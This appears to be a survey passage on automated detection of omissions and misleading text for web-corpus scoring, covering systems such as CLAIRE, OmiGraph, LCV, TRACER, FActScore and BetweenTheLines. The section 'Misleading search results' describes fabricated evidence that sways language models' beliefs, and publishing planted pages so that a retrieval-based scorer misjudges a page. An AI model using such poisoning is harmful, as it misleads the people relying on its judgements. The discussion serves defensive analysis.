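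Exact copies are easy to remove, and developers of web corpora already remove near-duplicates, but rewritten copies are harder to find. Zhukova and colleagues propose but do not test a method that traces which paragraphs of an article come from which earlier source, including paraphrases, before judging what the article omits. This would let a program count ten versions of one press release as a single source.

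Counting sources is also a problem because the most important fact may appear in only one of them. Jaradat and colleagues tried LexRank, an older summarising program that ranks a sentence higher when others resemble it, as one alternative to f. It did worse than the trained classifiers, which they attribute to important statements that few reports contain. In the invented example, two of the three reports give the sale date but only one gives the recovery rate of the untreated patients. A majority rule would add the sale date to report B and leave A and C unchanged.

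People make a similar mistake with large sources. According to *WikiGap* (2025), readers tend to assume the English Wikipedia contains everything in the other language editions. The French, Russian and Chinese editions have facts that the English one lacks, and participants reconsidered how complete the English edition was after using a tool that showed these facts beside its text. A developer who used the English edition as the reference for a web corpus would make the same assumption about every page.

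The pool can also contain falsehoods, and the subtraction treats important statements the same whether they are true or false. If two outlets print a false rumour and a third carefully leaves it out, the program may mark down the third. Jaradat and colleagues' annotators could label a statement as possibly incorrect, but the formula doesn't check whether it is true.

### Contradictions across Wikipedia

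Comparison can also start from a single fact instead of a group of articles on one event. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes taking one fact and searching the rest of the English Wikipedia for contradictions. For example, one article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

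Their system, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for passages related to a fact, reads them, searches again if necessary, and scores how likely the fact is to conflict with another. (*Latent Causal Void* and *Reasoning About the Unsaid* also bring in related texts, but to find omissions.) The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in Wikipedia. So at least 3.3% (±1.7 points) of the facts in the English Wikipedia conflict with another, and the true share may be higher because CLAIRE misses some conflicts.

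On a harder test set, CLAIRE ranked a random inconsistent fact above a random consistent one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its errors included confusing people with the same name, comparing figures from different years, and treating rounding differences or two people's conflicting beliefs as contradictions. A program that compared web pages to find omissions would have to avoid the same errors before it could assess whether a fact was material. CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with the search tools of their choice.

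Contradictions are easier to define than omissions, because a contradiction is just two statements that can't both be true. The remedy page doesn't contradict the trial report, which contains the same figure for the treated patients, so even a perfect contradiction detector wouldn't flag it. The trial report does contradict the conclusion that readers draw from the page, that the tablets work.

A developer could therefore have a model write down the conclusion a page implies and then search the corpus for evidence against it. The models in Yi's study could usually state such conclusions, although the context they received made this easier. Semnani and colleagues tested only facts stated in the text, and nearly half of those that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample were false alarms. Implied conclusions would probably produce more false alarms, since they are vaguer than a date or a title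 and reasonable readers may draw different ones.

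## Retrieval-augmented scoring

In retrieval-augmented scoring, a program searches an index for texts related to a page and scores the page together with the texts it finds. Searching a corpus for evidence against the page's implied conclusion is one form of this. Jaradat and colleagues' program needs a full set of reports on one event, but a developer can use retrieval-augmented scoring on any page for which the index holds something relevant.

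Two recent systems, OmiGraph (from *Reasoning About the Unsaid*) and LCV (from *Latent Causal Void*), use this method to look for omissions. Both retrieve news articles published just before a short post or claim and have a language model compare them with the post or claim. They then label it as real or as misinformation.

### How the two systems work

OmiGraph searches news from the three days before the post. It uses BERT to convert the post and each news item into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the items whose vectors are most similar to the post's. It splits the post and these items into segments of about a sentence. GPT-4o-mini then lists the news segments that the post left out and suggests a motive for each omission, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".

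The program next builds a graph whose nodes are the segments. It converts the suggested motives into vectors too, and attaches them to the links between segments. A neural network trained on labelled posts updates each segment's vector using the segments and motives linked to it, so information about what the post omitted can change how the program represents what the post includes. Finally, the program combines the result with an ordinary misinformation detector, such as a BERT model trained on the posts' text, and predicts the label.

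LCV uses a similar graph but attaches missing facts, instead of motives, to the links. It retrieves three news items from the preceding seven days, ranked by the words they share with the post. For each pair of a sentence and a news item, the model Llama-3.1-8B writes a short phrase stating a fact that is in the item but not in the sentence, or indicates that there is none.

It is easier to check whether a post omits a fact than why it does. OmiGraph's prompt tells GPT-4o-mini that the omissions are intentional, so the model attributes motives even to innocent posts. One real post describes a routine inspection by a power company in Nanjing. The search returned an item about tight power supplies in southern China, and the model explained the post's omission of it as an attempt to avoid worrying people about shortages. The trained network then has to learn that real news can also be assigned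 suspicious motives.

LCV's phrases don't show whether a fact is material, though. For the remedy page, the rise in the maker's share price would be as valid an answer as the untreated patients' recovery rate, so the network has to learn from the labels which missing facts matter.

### One post from start to finish

A post in the English data, labeled misinformation, claims that Chicago officials adopted "an official policy of protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph's search returned four items. One was about the officials' response to a threat to withhold public safety grants, and another about the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over such a threat. The third was headlined "When The Police Are Criminals, Mexicans Have No One To Turn To", and the fourth was a vague fragment about national safety and the economy.

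GPT-4o-mini chose the item about the lawsuit as the omitted information. In it, Mayor Rahm Emanuel says that Chicago won't let its police officers become "political pawns in a debate". The model suggested that the post left this out to obscure the context of the city's stance, including its defence of police autonomy. OmiGraph correctly classified the post as misinformation.

The label is right, but the mayor's remark would probably not change a reader's conclusion. To judge whether the city protects criminals, as the post leads readers to ask, they need to know how the policy treats people accused or convicted of crimes. None of the four published extracts includes this information, so the system can apparently reach the right label without finding the omission that matters.

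LCV's main example is more convincing. A post attributes street protests to a mayor's speech, and the retrieved items mention a budget crisis, stalled union negotiations that triggered the protests, and a tentative agreement. With these facts on the links, LCV's verdict changed from real with low confidence to fake with high confidence. A reader who learned about the negotiations would surely change their mind about the cause of the protests too.

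### What the scores show

Both systems use data from Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Zoom Out and Observe*. The main results on the 1,289 English test posts were:

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, post alone | 0.711 |
| OmiGraph with BERT | 0.753 |
| OmiGraph, omissions imagined without guidance | 0.734 |
| OmiGraph, omissions imagined from a list of types | 0.742 |
| LCV | 0.786 |
| LCV, retrieved news but no written missing facts | 0.757 |
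| LCV without retrieval | 0.742 |

On the Chinese data, OmiGraph raised BERT's score from 0.785 to 0.841, and LCV reached 0.887.

Sheng and colleagues had already used the same news without looking for omissions. Their method measured how popular a post's subject was and how much the post differed from the coverage, and it raised BERT's English score only from 0.709 to 0.718. In LCV's results, attaching the retrieved news added 0.015, and writing out the missing facts added another 0.030. This suggests that it helps to state the difference between two texts instead of leaving the classifier to infer it.

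But these scores don't measure how well either system detects omissions. Posts are labelled only as real or fake, so a post about an invented event counts as misinformation even if it leaves nothing out. Sheng and colleagues also dropped posts labelled neutral, which may have included some half-truths.

The texts are also very short, averaging 1.46 sentences in the English test set, so most omit almost everything about their subject. The retrieved "articles" are headlines, some with a short description, from the *Huffington Post*, NPR and the *Daily Mail*. A headline about the cold tablets would probably not give the recovery rate of the untreated patients, even if the article did. LCV already scores 0.031 above BERT without retrieval, although such short texts give its graph little structure to use. That part of its advantage can't come from finding omitted facts in the news.

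LCV's lead of 0.026 over OmiGraph is doubtful too. *Latent Causal Void* compares LCV with OmiGraph's best published score, 0.761, because no faithful reimplementation was available. OmiGraph reached that score with a stronger detector than BERT. The two systems also used different language models and retrieval settings, so the difference doesn't isolate the benefit of writing out missing facts. The paper calls the difference significant based on a paired t-test over three runs, but a paired test needs matching runs of both systems.

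The other figures also have problems. The paper describes its remaining baselines as rerun, yet their average scores match those in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* to four decimal places. The scores match even for a language model asked directly for a verdict, although one team used GPT-4o-mini and the other names Llama-3.1-8B. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical scores in two languages. LCV's macro-F1 on the Chinese data is also higher than its accuracy of 0.883, which is impossible with two classes. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on LCV's scores.

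### When the model imagines the omission

OmiGraph also tests a version without retrieval, in which GPT-4o-mini sees only the post and generates information the post might have omitted. With no further guidance, this version scored 0.734, achieving 55% of the gain seen with real news. When the prompt listed the eight types of omission the researchers had identified earlier, the score rose to 0.742, or 73% of the gain. The two prompts used an average of 391 and 571 tokens (word fragments) per post, compared with 952 with retrieval.

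This could mean that the model's stored knowledge replaced most of the retrieved news, but the published examples suggest a different explanation. One Chinese post describes patients rushing to register at a Beijing hospital when it opens. Without guidance, the model suggested that the post had left out details of the hospital's capacity and the reason for the rush. With the list of types, it suggested comparative data about healthcare in other countries.

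These are descriptions of facts that might be missing, not the facts themselves. A model could write them about a hospital it had never encountered in training. The gain may therefore come from general knowledge of how people write misleading posts, which can improve average accuracy, but the two-worlds argument still applies. Given the remedy page, the model would describe a missing comparison with untreated patients whether or not the tablets worked.

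The model may also have been trained on the stories. The English posts date from 2014 to 2018, and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so its training data could easily include fact-checks of the same posts. Sheng and colleagues tried to keep fact-checks out of the search results by including only news from before the date of each claim, but that doesn't affect what a model learned in training.

GPT-4o-mini's performance when it judged the posts directly is evidence against simple recall. Its macro-F1 was only 0.556, far below BERT's, and a model that remembered most of the verdicts should have done better. Partial memories might still have helped, because its scores imply that it called about three quarters of the posts fake, and a trained network could correct for such a bias. A test on posts written after the model's training ended would separate memory from general knowledge, but neither paper includes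 one.

### Recognising a half-truth

In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) tested omission more directly. They collected about 15,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked and built a system, TRACER, to identify claims that are accurate but misleading. In their example, a politician says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working.

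TRACER first separates the evidence a claim presents from the evidence it omits. For example, official statistics confirm the unemployment rate in one claim, but the claim omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, that the figures no longer counted many discouraged workers, and that hospitality and retail had grown strongly.

A language model then writes down the message that the claim implies (here, that the policies are a success) and the assumptions that message depends on. For each assumption, the model checks whether the message would still hold if the assumption were false. If not, TRACER looks for omitted evidence that bears on the assumption. The facts about part-time work and discouraged workers are material because they undermine the message, while the growth in hospitality is not.

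Tang and colleagues added TRACER to an existing fact-checking method and tested it on 2,000 claims. The F1 on half-true claims rose from 0.444 to 0.605, mostly because recall rose from 0.379 to 0.668. Labelling every claim half-true would have given an F1 of 0.34.

But the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles. A reporter had already found the omitted facts and included them because they mattered to the claim. The test therefore shows that a program can often recognise a material omission when it is given the missing fact, but not that it can find that fact itself.

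The articles may also have revealed some of the answers. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that explain PolitiFact's ruling, but fact-checkers also comment on claims elsewhere in the articles. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, removed such comments, including remarks that a claim left something out, by hand from the evidence for about 3,000 claims. The macro-F1 of the models they tested fell by 22% on average. The effect on TRACER would probably be smaller, because their unedited evidence also contained statements of the verdict.

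### Searching for a fact that isn't in the text

Without a fact-checker's article, a program has to search for the omitted fact. The page doesn't contain that fact, so the program can't use the words that express it as a query.

OmiGraph and LCV use the post itself as the query. This works if the missing fact appears in a document on the same subject. A search for the name of the cold tablets could well find the trial report. But it would also find other pages that copied the leaflet, and a program that ranks results by similarity would put these first because they are almost identical to the remedy page. If the program keeps only three results, the trial report might not be among them.

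Topic search is less promising for the article about a 15% rise in crime, which omits that the police changed how they count incidents. They may have announced this months earlier, in a notice about recording practices that didn't mention the district or any rise in crime. A search for similar text could easily miss the notice, and a limit of three or seven days would exclude it.

A program can sometimes reach such documents in steps. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, a second that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. The third passage has almost no words in common with the claim, but a program that has read the other two can search for Alder. Here the claim specifies what the program needs to find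 out, whereas nothing in the crime article indicates that a counting method matters.

Generated questions can supply that hint. Shukla and colleagues built a system in which one model writes questions about a claim without seeing the evidence, a second answers them from the evidence, and a third chooses the label. The first model also sees the earlier answers, so it can ask follow-up questions. They set a limit of ten questions because asking more brought little or no improvement.

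A model with general knowledge of drug trials could use the remedy page to generate a search for how many untreated patients recovered. The search could supply this trial's result, so the model would need much less stored knowledge than if it had to recall every trial. The omissions that OmiGraph generates could also be used as search queries. For example, "comparative data about healthcare situations in other countries" contains no facts but would be a reasonable query.

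*Reasoning About the Unsaid* doesn't test this use. Shukla and colleagues supplied the evidence for each claim, so their results don't show whether the questions would retrieve it from a large index. Like templates, the model's questions can also uncover only the omissions they target.

### When no document has the answer

Even a good question won't retrieve the answer if nobody has published it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence against the claim itself, such as official statistics that contradicted it, in only 20 cases. In 49 cases, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source was unreliable or didn't support it. Of the other six claims, they rejected five because no trustworthy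 evidence supported them and one based on what experts said.

One claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No newspaper would have had reason to report that vaccine production was not killing sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Glockner and colleagues point out that a search based only on the claim's content is circular here. A program would have to know the claim was false to connect it with the mistaken assumption, but it needs that connection to show the claim is false.

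Although these were false claims rather than omissions, tracing the source would often help with omissions too. If the remedy page links to the trial report, a program can follow the link without having to write a search query. But the author who copied a leaflet may not have cited a source.

A search usually returns something even when nobody has published the missing fact, because the program takes the closest matches. For the post about the Beijing hospital, OmiGraph retrieved a story about a six-seat van modified to carry 51 people. LCV's model can answer that a retrieved news item contains no missing fact, but that answer applies only to the retrieved item. As with cross-document comparison, a developer would need to store a second figure with the score, in this case how relevant the results were.

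Glockner and colleagues also criticise datasets in which the evidence includes the fact-check of the claim. A system that learns to look for a published verdict will fail on new claims that nobody has checked. This objection matters less for pretraining data, because most pages in a web crawl are months or years old and a developer can legitimately use corrections published since. OmiGraph and LCV search only news from before a post. That restriction is fair for testing early detection, but it would needlessly exclude later corrections from a finished corpus.

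### Misleading search results

A search can also return false evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 false or misleading claims that GPT-4.1 had derived from real news articles. Some of the hardest claims stayed close to the original article but left out important context. The researchers then had the model invent supporting evidence, such as expert statements, and revise it until it no longer contradicted widely known facts.

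Seven models rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Fabricated evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. For GPT-5, the average rating of the hardest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The models' initial doubts gave them little protection against well-written fabrications, though genuine reports among the search results would probably reduce the effect.

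A company that sells useless tablets could exploit this by publishing pages claiming that only half of the untreated patients recovered. A scorer that retrieved those pages might conclude that the remedy page had left out nothing unfavourable. A competitor could invent an adverse result so that the scorer marked down a fair page for omitting it. Neither tactic affects a per-document classifier, because it doesn't search for other pages.

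Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model infer the intent behind the evidence and warn the rating model. For a corpus, it may be simpler to give more weight to sources that a company can't easily write itself, such as trial registries and regulators' files, but many subjects have no such source.

### Errors in searching and errors in judgement

When a retrieval-augmented scorer gets a page wrong, a developer needs to know whether the search missed the evidence or the model misjudged it. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these two errors for ordinary fact-checking. They tested an open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from three datasets. Two of the datasets are based on Wikipedia, and the third, AVeriTeC, contains real-world claims with evidence from the web.

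In one condition, the model searched small collections that contained little besides the evidence that human annotators had used. In the other, it searched about 21 million passages from Wikipedia for the Wikipedia claims and archived web pages with 55 million passages for the rest. In both, it could read at most eight passages before giving a verdict. Using the claim as the only query, it made these errors on the 228 claims that had annotated evidence:

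| Cause or stage of the error | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search didn't find all the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| The program found it but didn't pass all of it on | 2 | 3 |
| The model had the evidence but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

In the small collections, where almost any search would succeed, the model had the evidence in 90% of the errors. In the full collections, the evidence was missing or did not reach the model in 76% of the errors. These categories show where evidence was lost, but not necessarily why the verdict was wrong, because other passages may have been sufficient. For the real-world claims in the full collections, "had the evidence" means only that the model received a passage from every page the annotators had cited, not necessarily the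 right one.

Some errors occurred even though the model interpreted the evidence correctly. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model received a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found that no passage backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information". A check that compared the verdict with the model's reasoning could have corrected this error, but better retrieval would not have.

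Pavlíček and colleagues also let the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches. The full Wikipedia collection contained complete evidence for 19 claims where the single search had missed at least part of it. Follow-up queries written by the model completed the evidence for at most three claims in each dataset. An agent that planned its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, without a clear gain in accuracy. On 714 further claims, it scored 1.5 percentage points below the single search, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger model might write better queries, but these results give little reason to expect a small model to find omitted facts just by searching longer.

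More related text can make the verdicts worse. The correct answer for 65 of the Wikipedia claims was "not enough information". The system gave that answer for 49 of them when it searched the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, but for only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. It usually got the others wrong because the model found related passages and treated them as decisive. An omission scorer could make the same mistake. It could flag or clear a page about an obscure trial because it found plenty of text about the drug, even though it found nothing about the untreated patients.

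AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking is the closest to omission. Only six of the 293 claims had this label, and the single search of the full collections led to a correct verdict on one of them. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a recent AVeriTeC competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on this label.

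## Splitting a text into claims

A search-based scorer usually gives one verdict for a whole page, although a page can mix true and false statements. Claim decomposition means splitting a text into short statements and checking each one. It can show a developer which statement is false, but a page that misleads by omission may not contain a false statement.

### A misleading page that passes

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of the method. It graded biographies that language models had written, checking the statements against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) uses Google instead. It splits an answer into self-contained facts, discards those irrelevant to the question, and has a language model search repeatedly for evidence on the rest (*PASS-FC*, 2025). Newer systems refine these steps but keep the same outline, according to a summary of four of them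 in *ElementCheck* (2026).

Suppose that a seller's page reads: "We tested our cold tablets in a hospital trial. Of 200 patients who took them, 180 recovered within a week. They go on sale in March." A program would check it in five steps:

1. **Extract the statements.** A language model finds four: the seller ran a hospital trial, 200 patients took the tablets, 180 of them recovered within a week, and they go on sale in March.
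2. **Make each statement understandable on its own.** "They go on sale in March" becomes "The cold tablets go on sale in March".
3. **Find evidence.** The program searches for each statement. It finds the trial report for the first three and a pharmacy's catalogue for the fourth.
4. **Give a verdict on each.** The evidence supports all four.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** FActScore divides the number of supported statements by the total, which gives 4/4, or 1.

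The page gets a perfect score because the program checks only whether the trial report supports the page's four statements. The report the program retrieved also states that 181 of 200 untreated patients recovered, which would show that the page is misleading. If the seller had included this fact, the page would have had five supported statements out of five and the same score.

A stricter way of combining the verdicts wouldn't help. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a rule that rejects a whole claim if the evidence refutes any part of it, but here the evidence refutes nothing. The program could flag the page if it also checked the implied conclusion that the tablets work, as Tang and colleagues' TRACER does for political claims. But a program that extracts only what the page states won't check that conclusion.

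Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human-written text with "intentional or implicit deception". They give the example of an accurate but incomplete biography, which mentions that Mary I of England lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen.

### Precision and recall of facts

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a text's statements that the evidence supports. Omission lowers factual recall, the share of the facts a text should contain that it does contain:

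precision = supported statements / all statements in the text

recall = reference facts that the text covers / all reference facts

To measure precision, a program checks the statements in the text, but to measure recall, it needs a list of reference facts from another source and has to check whether the text includes each one.

SAFE's developers set a target number of facts instead of making such a list. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for recall as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported facts and K is the target. With a target of four, the seller's page gets full marks for recall as well as precision. A higher target would lower its recall score, but the seller could make up the difference by adding the colour of the tablets and the name of the hospital.

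Later projects compile actual lists of facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built reference lists for 1,096 questions. For some questions, they took facts from popular answers on Reddit. For the others, four language models wrote answers, and the researchers kept the facts that a search confirmed. Among the models tested, those with the highest precision didn't always have the highest recall. A fact that all four answer-writing models left out would be missing from the list too, so omitting it wouldn't lower a text's recall.

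*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) takes facts from retrieved documents and weights them by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, where a salience of 5 means that leaving the fact out would seriously harm the answer. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, in the main version, adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers divided by the total importance of all the facts.

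Suppose that the question is whether the tablets work, and that the reference list has three facts. The model gives both recovery rates the top ratings, for an importance of 2 each, and rates the sale date 2 on both scales, for an importance of 0.5:

| Page | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the treated patients' rate and the sale date | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2.5/4.5 = 0.56 |
| Gives both recovery rates but no sale date | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/4.5 = 0.89 |

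Unlike plain recall, weighted recall distinguishes the misleading page from the fair one. But the result depends on the ratings and on whether the search found the trial report.

The second condition may have failed often in the paper's own tests. On biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13% and a recall of 9%. In 2023, human checkers with access to Wikipedia gave the older ChatGPT a precision of 58%. GPT-4o-mini is very unlikely to be that much worse, and the program marked far more statements as unsupported than as contradicted, so the retrieved passages probably lacked many true facts. The reference lists came from the same passages, so the recall figures are doubtful too. Jafari and colleagues warn that missing evidence can distort recall.

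Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every fact that an answer should contain. They assume instead that someone has supplied a set of sources with all the key information, and they compare three ways of finding what an answer omits from them. People checked the best version of each on the same 50 examples:

| Method | Fully correct results |
|---|---|
| Split the answer and the sources into statements, then compare pairs of statements | 48% |
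| Write questions, answer them from each text, then compare the answers | 66% |
| Give one model all the texts and ask what is missing | 88% |

The method that relied most on splitting did worst. Dejl and colleagues suggest this was because the model judged each pair of statements without the surrounding text. The method also needs 2,360 comparisons for an answer with 10 statements and sources with 40. But the single prompt varied more in accuracy from model to model, and with long sources it sometimes failed to match facts that the answer had worded differently.

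All these systems grade answers to a question, and the question helps determine which facts are relevant. A web page doesn't come with a question, so a developer would first need a model to work out what question the page raises, and a wrong guess would produce the wrong list of facts.

### True statements arranged to mislead

Precision can also miss deception when a text leaves nothing out. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with the MontageLie benchmark. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

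The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new text in which each event followed the last. In the easiest versions, 80 to 90% of the pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5 to 15% were. People checked 200 of the texts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

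Each evaluator received the full source and scored how well a summary matched it. The figures show how often the evaluator ranked a faithful summary above a rearranged one, where guessing would get 50%:

| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, checking single facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, checking single sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
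| DoveScore, checking facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although it used the same model as the evaluator that read the whole text. It had all the evidence it needed but lost the order of events when it split the summary into single facts. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also checks single facts but then compares the order of events in the summary with the order in the source. This made up for the performance lost by splitting, but DoveScore did barely better than giving the model the whole text. Neither approach did well, though the models tested were all small or are now old, so current ones may do better.

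Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied texts that combine true facts about different people with the same name. They chose 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, and had language models write a biography for each name from retrieved passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

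Their corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, and then checks the whole group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

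Llama looked more accurate than Tulu when annotators checked its facts separately, but less accurate when they checked them together. The Hanley biography also fits the definition of missing context, because one more true sentence, saying that there were two men with that name, would correct the reader's mistake. D-FActScore can catch this omission because no single page supports all the mixed facts. It would not catch the omission on the seller's page this way, since one trial report supports everything the page says about the trial.

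Neither correction covers every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence in which Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, and Chiang and Lee say their score doesn't address the false "because".

### What splitting loses

Splitting can also remove context that the text included. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had extracted from model answers. They judged 12.7% incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The splitter left out the condition, so the extracted claim read as a forecast.

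If the splitter drops a condition from a statement, a program that checks the shortened version may mark a fair page as wrong. Dropping a condition can also hide an omission. Suppose one page says a drug helped patients over 65, and another says only that it helped. If the splitter drops the age limit from the first page, both pages seem to make the same claim, and comparing them won't show that the second page left it out.

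These errors may matter less in some settings. *VetScore* (2026) describes a system that checks answers about animal health. Its developers examined 120 split passages and found problems in 11, mostly minor ones. Correcting these problems changed the affected passages' scores by 0.07 on average. The developers found no omissions, but they were checking their own splitter, and in only one field.

Developers have tried to preserve the conditions. Liu and colleagues use three language models to flag incomplete facts, then have a model restore the missing context. Their method left 19% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative. *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact with its qualifiers, but its splitter makes more structural mistakes on long, abstract sentences.

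The way a program splits a claim can greatly affect accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) compared filling in a fixed form, which has slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, with flexibly splitting a claim into however many statements it contains. On short claims from the dataset FEVER, the model Gemma2-9B was right 88.7% of the time without splitting, 61.1% with the fixed form and 93.3% with flexible splitting. Checking the slots again against the full claim raised the fixed form's accuracy to 78.7%. But restoring the full claim can't supply a fact the claim never contained. Dey and Collomosse have a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until omitted context defeats it, and they say their method doesn't solve this problem.

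Even for ordinary fact-checking, the benefit of splitting varies. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy while costing two to four times as much. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims about numbers, splitting raised macro-F1 by 31.6%, probably because such claims often combine several figures that need separate evidence. Splitting too little is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes claims with several parts that a model accepted because it had evidence for one part.

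### Making articles comparable

Splitting is more useful for finding omissions when the claims come from several articles. Even if two articles differ in length, order and wording, a program can check whether each contains a particular claim. *BetweenTheLines* (Trajkov, Grobelnik and Mladenic Grobelnik, 2025) presents a system that does this for Slovene news.

The system takes three to ten articles, one from each publisher, that an existing news service has grouped as covering the same event. GPT-4o-mini reads them all and lists the story's 8 to 15 central claims. Then, in a separate request for each article, the model marks every claim as confirmed, partly confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. The result is a table with a row for each claim and a column for each publisher, in which "not mentioned" marks a possible omission.

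The researchers compared this with a single prompt that contained all the articles and instructions. They checked 797 entries by hand, 294 from the single prompt and 503 from the separate steps:

| | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 33.0% | 4.67% |
| Claims marked present when absent, or the reverse | 28.0% | 0.79% |
| Rows with at least one wrong entry | 95.3% | 21.5% |

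The separate steps cost between $0.008 and $0.015 per event, including a second analysis of how each article portrays people and organisations. The test covered only five events, and the two versions produced different lists of claims, so they weren't labelling exactly the same things. Still, the difference is large and appeared in all five.

This seems to conflict with Dejl and colleagues' results, in which a single prompt did best and splitting did worst. One likely reason is that Dejl and colleagues' splitting method compared isolated statements with each other, whereas Trajkov and colleagues' system compares a statement with a whole article, so the model can use the context to recognise a paraphrase. The single-prompt task for Slovene news was also harder than Dejl and colleagues', because the model had to fill in the whole table for several articles at once.

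### Deciding which absent claims matter

The 4.67% measures whether the model correctly marked claims as present or absent, not whether the list contained the right claims or whether leaving one out misled anyone.

The system makes part of that judgement at the start, when the model chooses the central claims. If only one article out of ten reports the untreated patients' recovery rate, the model might not select it as central, and the table would have no row for it. Trajkov and colleagues didn't test how often this happens. They also told the model to choose "partly confirmed" over "not mentioned" when in doubt, because it had been reporting too many omissions. This reduces false alarms but could hide the omission when an article mentions a trial and leaves out its most important result.

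Whoever reads the table has to make the rest of the judgement. For a summit between Russia and China, the list included Vladimir Putin's dismissal of a possible Russian attack on Europe as "hysteria", and the signing of about 20 agreements on energy, aviation and other subjects. An article about European security could leave out the agreements without misleading anyone, but one about trade between the two countries probably couldn't. The table would show "not mentioned" for both articles.

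PolitiFact's fact-checkers make this judgement whenever they grade a claim. In the definitions that Shukla and colleagues reproduce, a "true" statement is accurate and has nothing significant missing, a "mostly true" one needs clarification or additional information, and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. The grade therefore depends on both how accurate the words are and how much the missing facts matter.

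A program could attempt something similar by checking, for each absent claim, whether the article's main message would still hold if readers knew it. TRACER applies a test like this to political claims, and weighted recall uses importance ratings for a related purpose. Trajkov and colleagues' system uses neither this kind of test nor importance ratings.

### Adding the missing detail

Once a program has found an important omission, a developer could add the missing fact instead of discarding the page. Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of deception*, tried this with short political claims. Their example of a half-truth is "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023", which omits that the government will provide the gadgets. Without that fact, a reader might buy one unnecessarily.

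Their system first uses a BERT classifier to label a claim true, half-true or false, based on one or two sentences of evidence. If the claim is half-true or false, the system blanks out the misleading words, and a language model called T5 fills the blanks using the evidence. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.82, and the researchers report that 85% of the rewrites debunked the claim.

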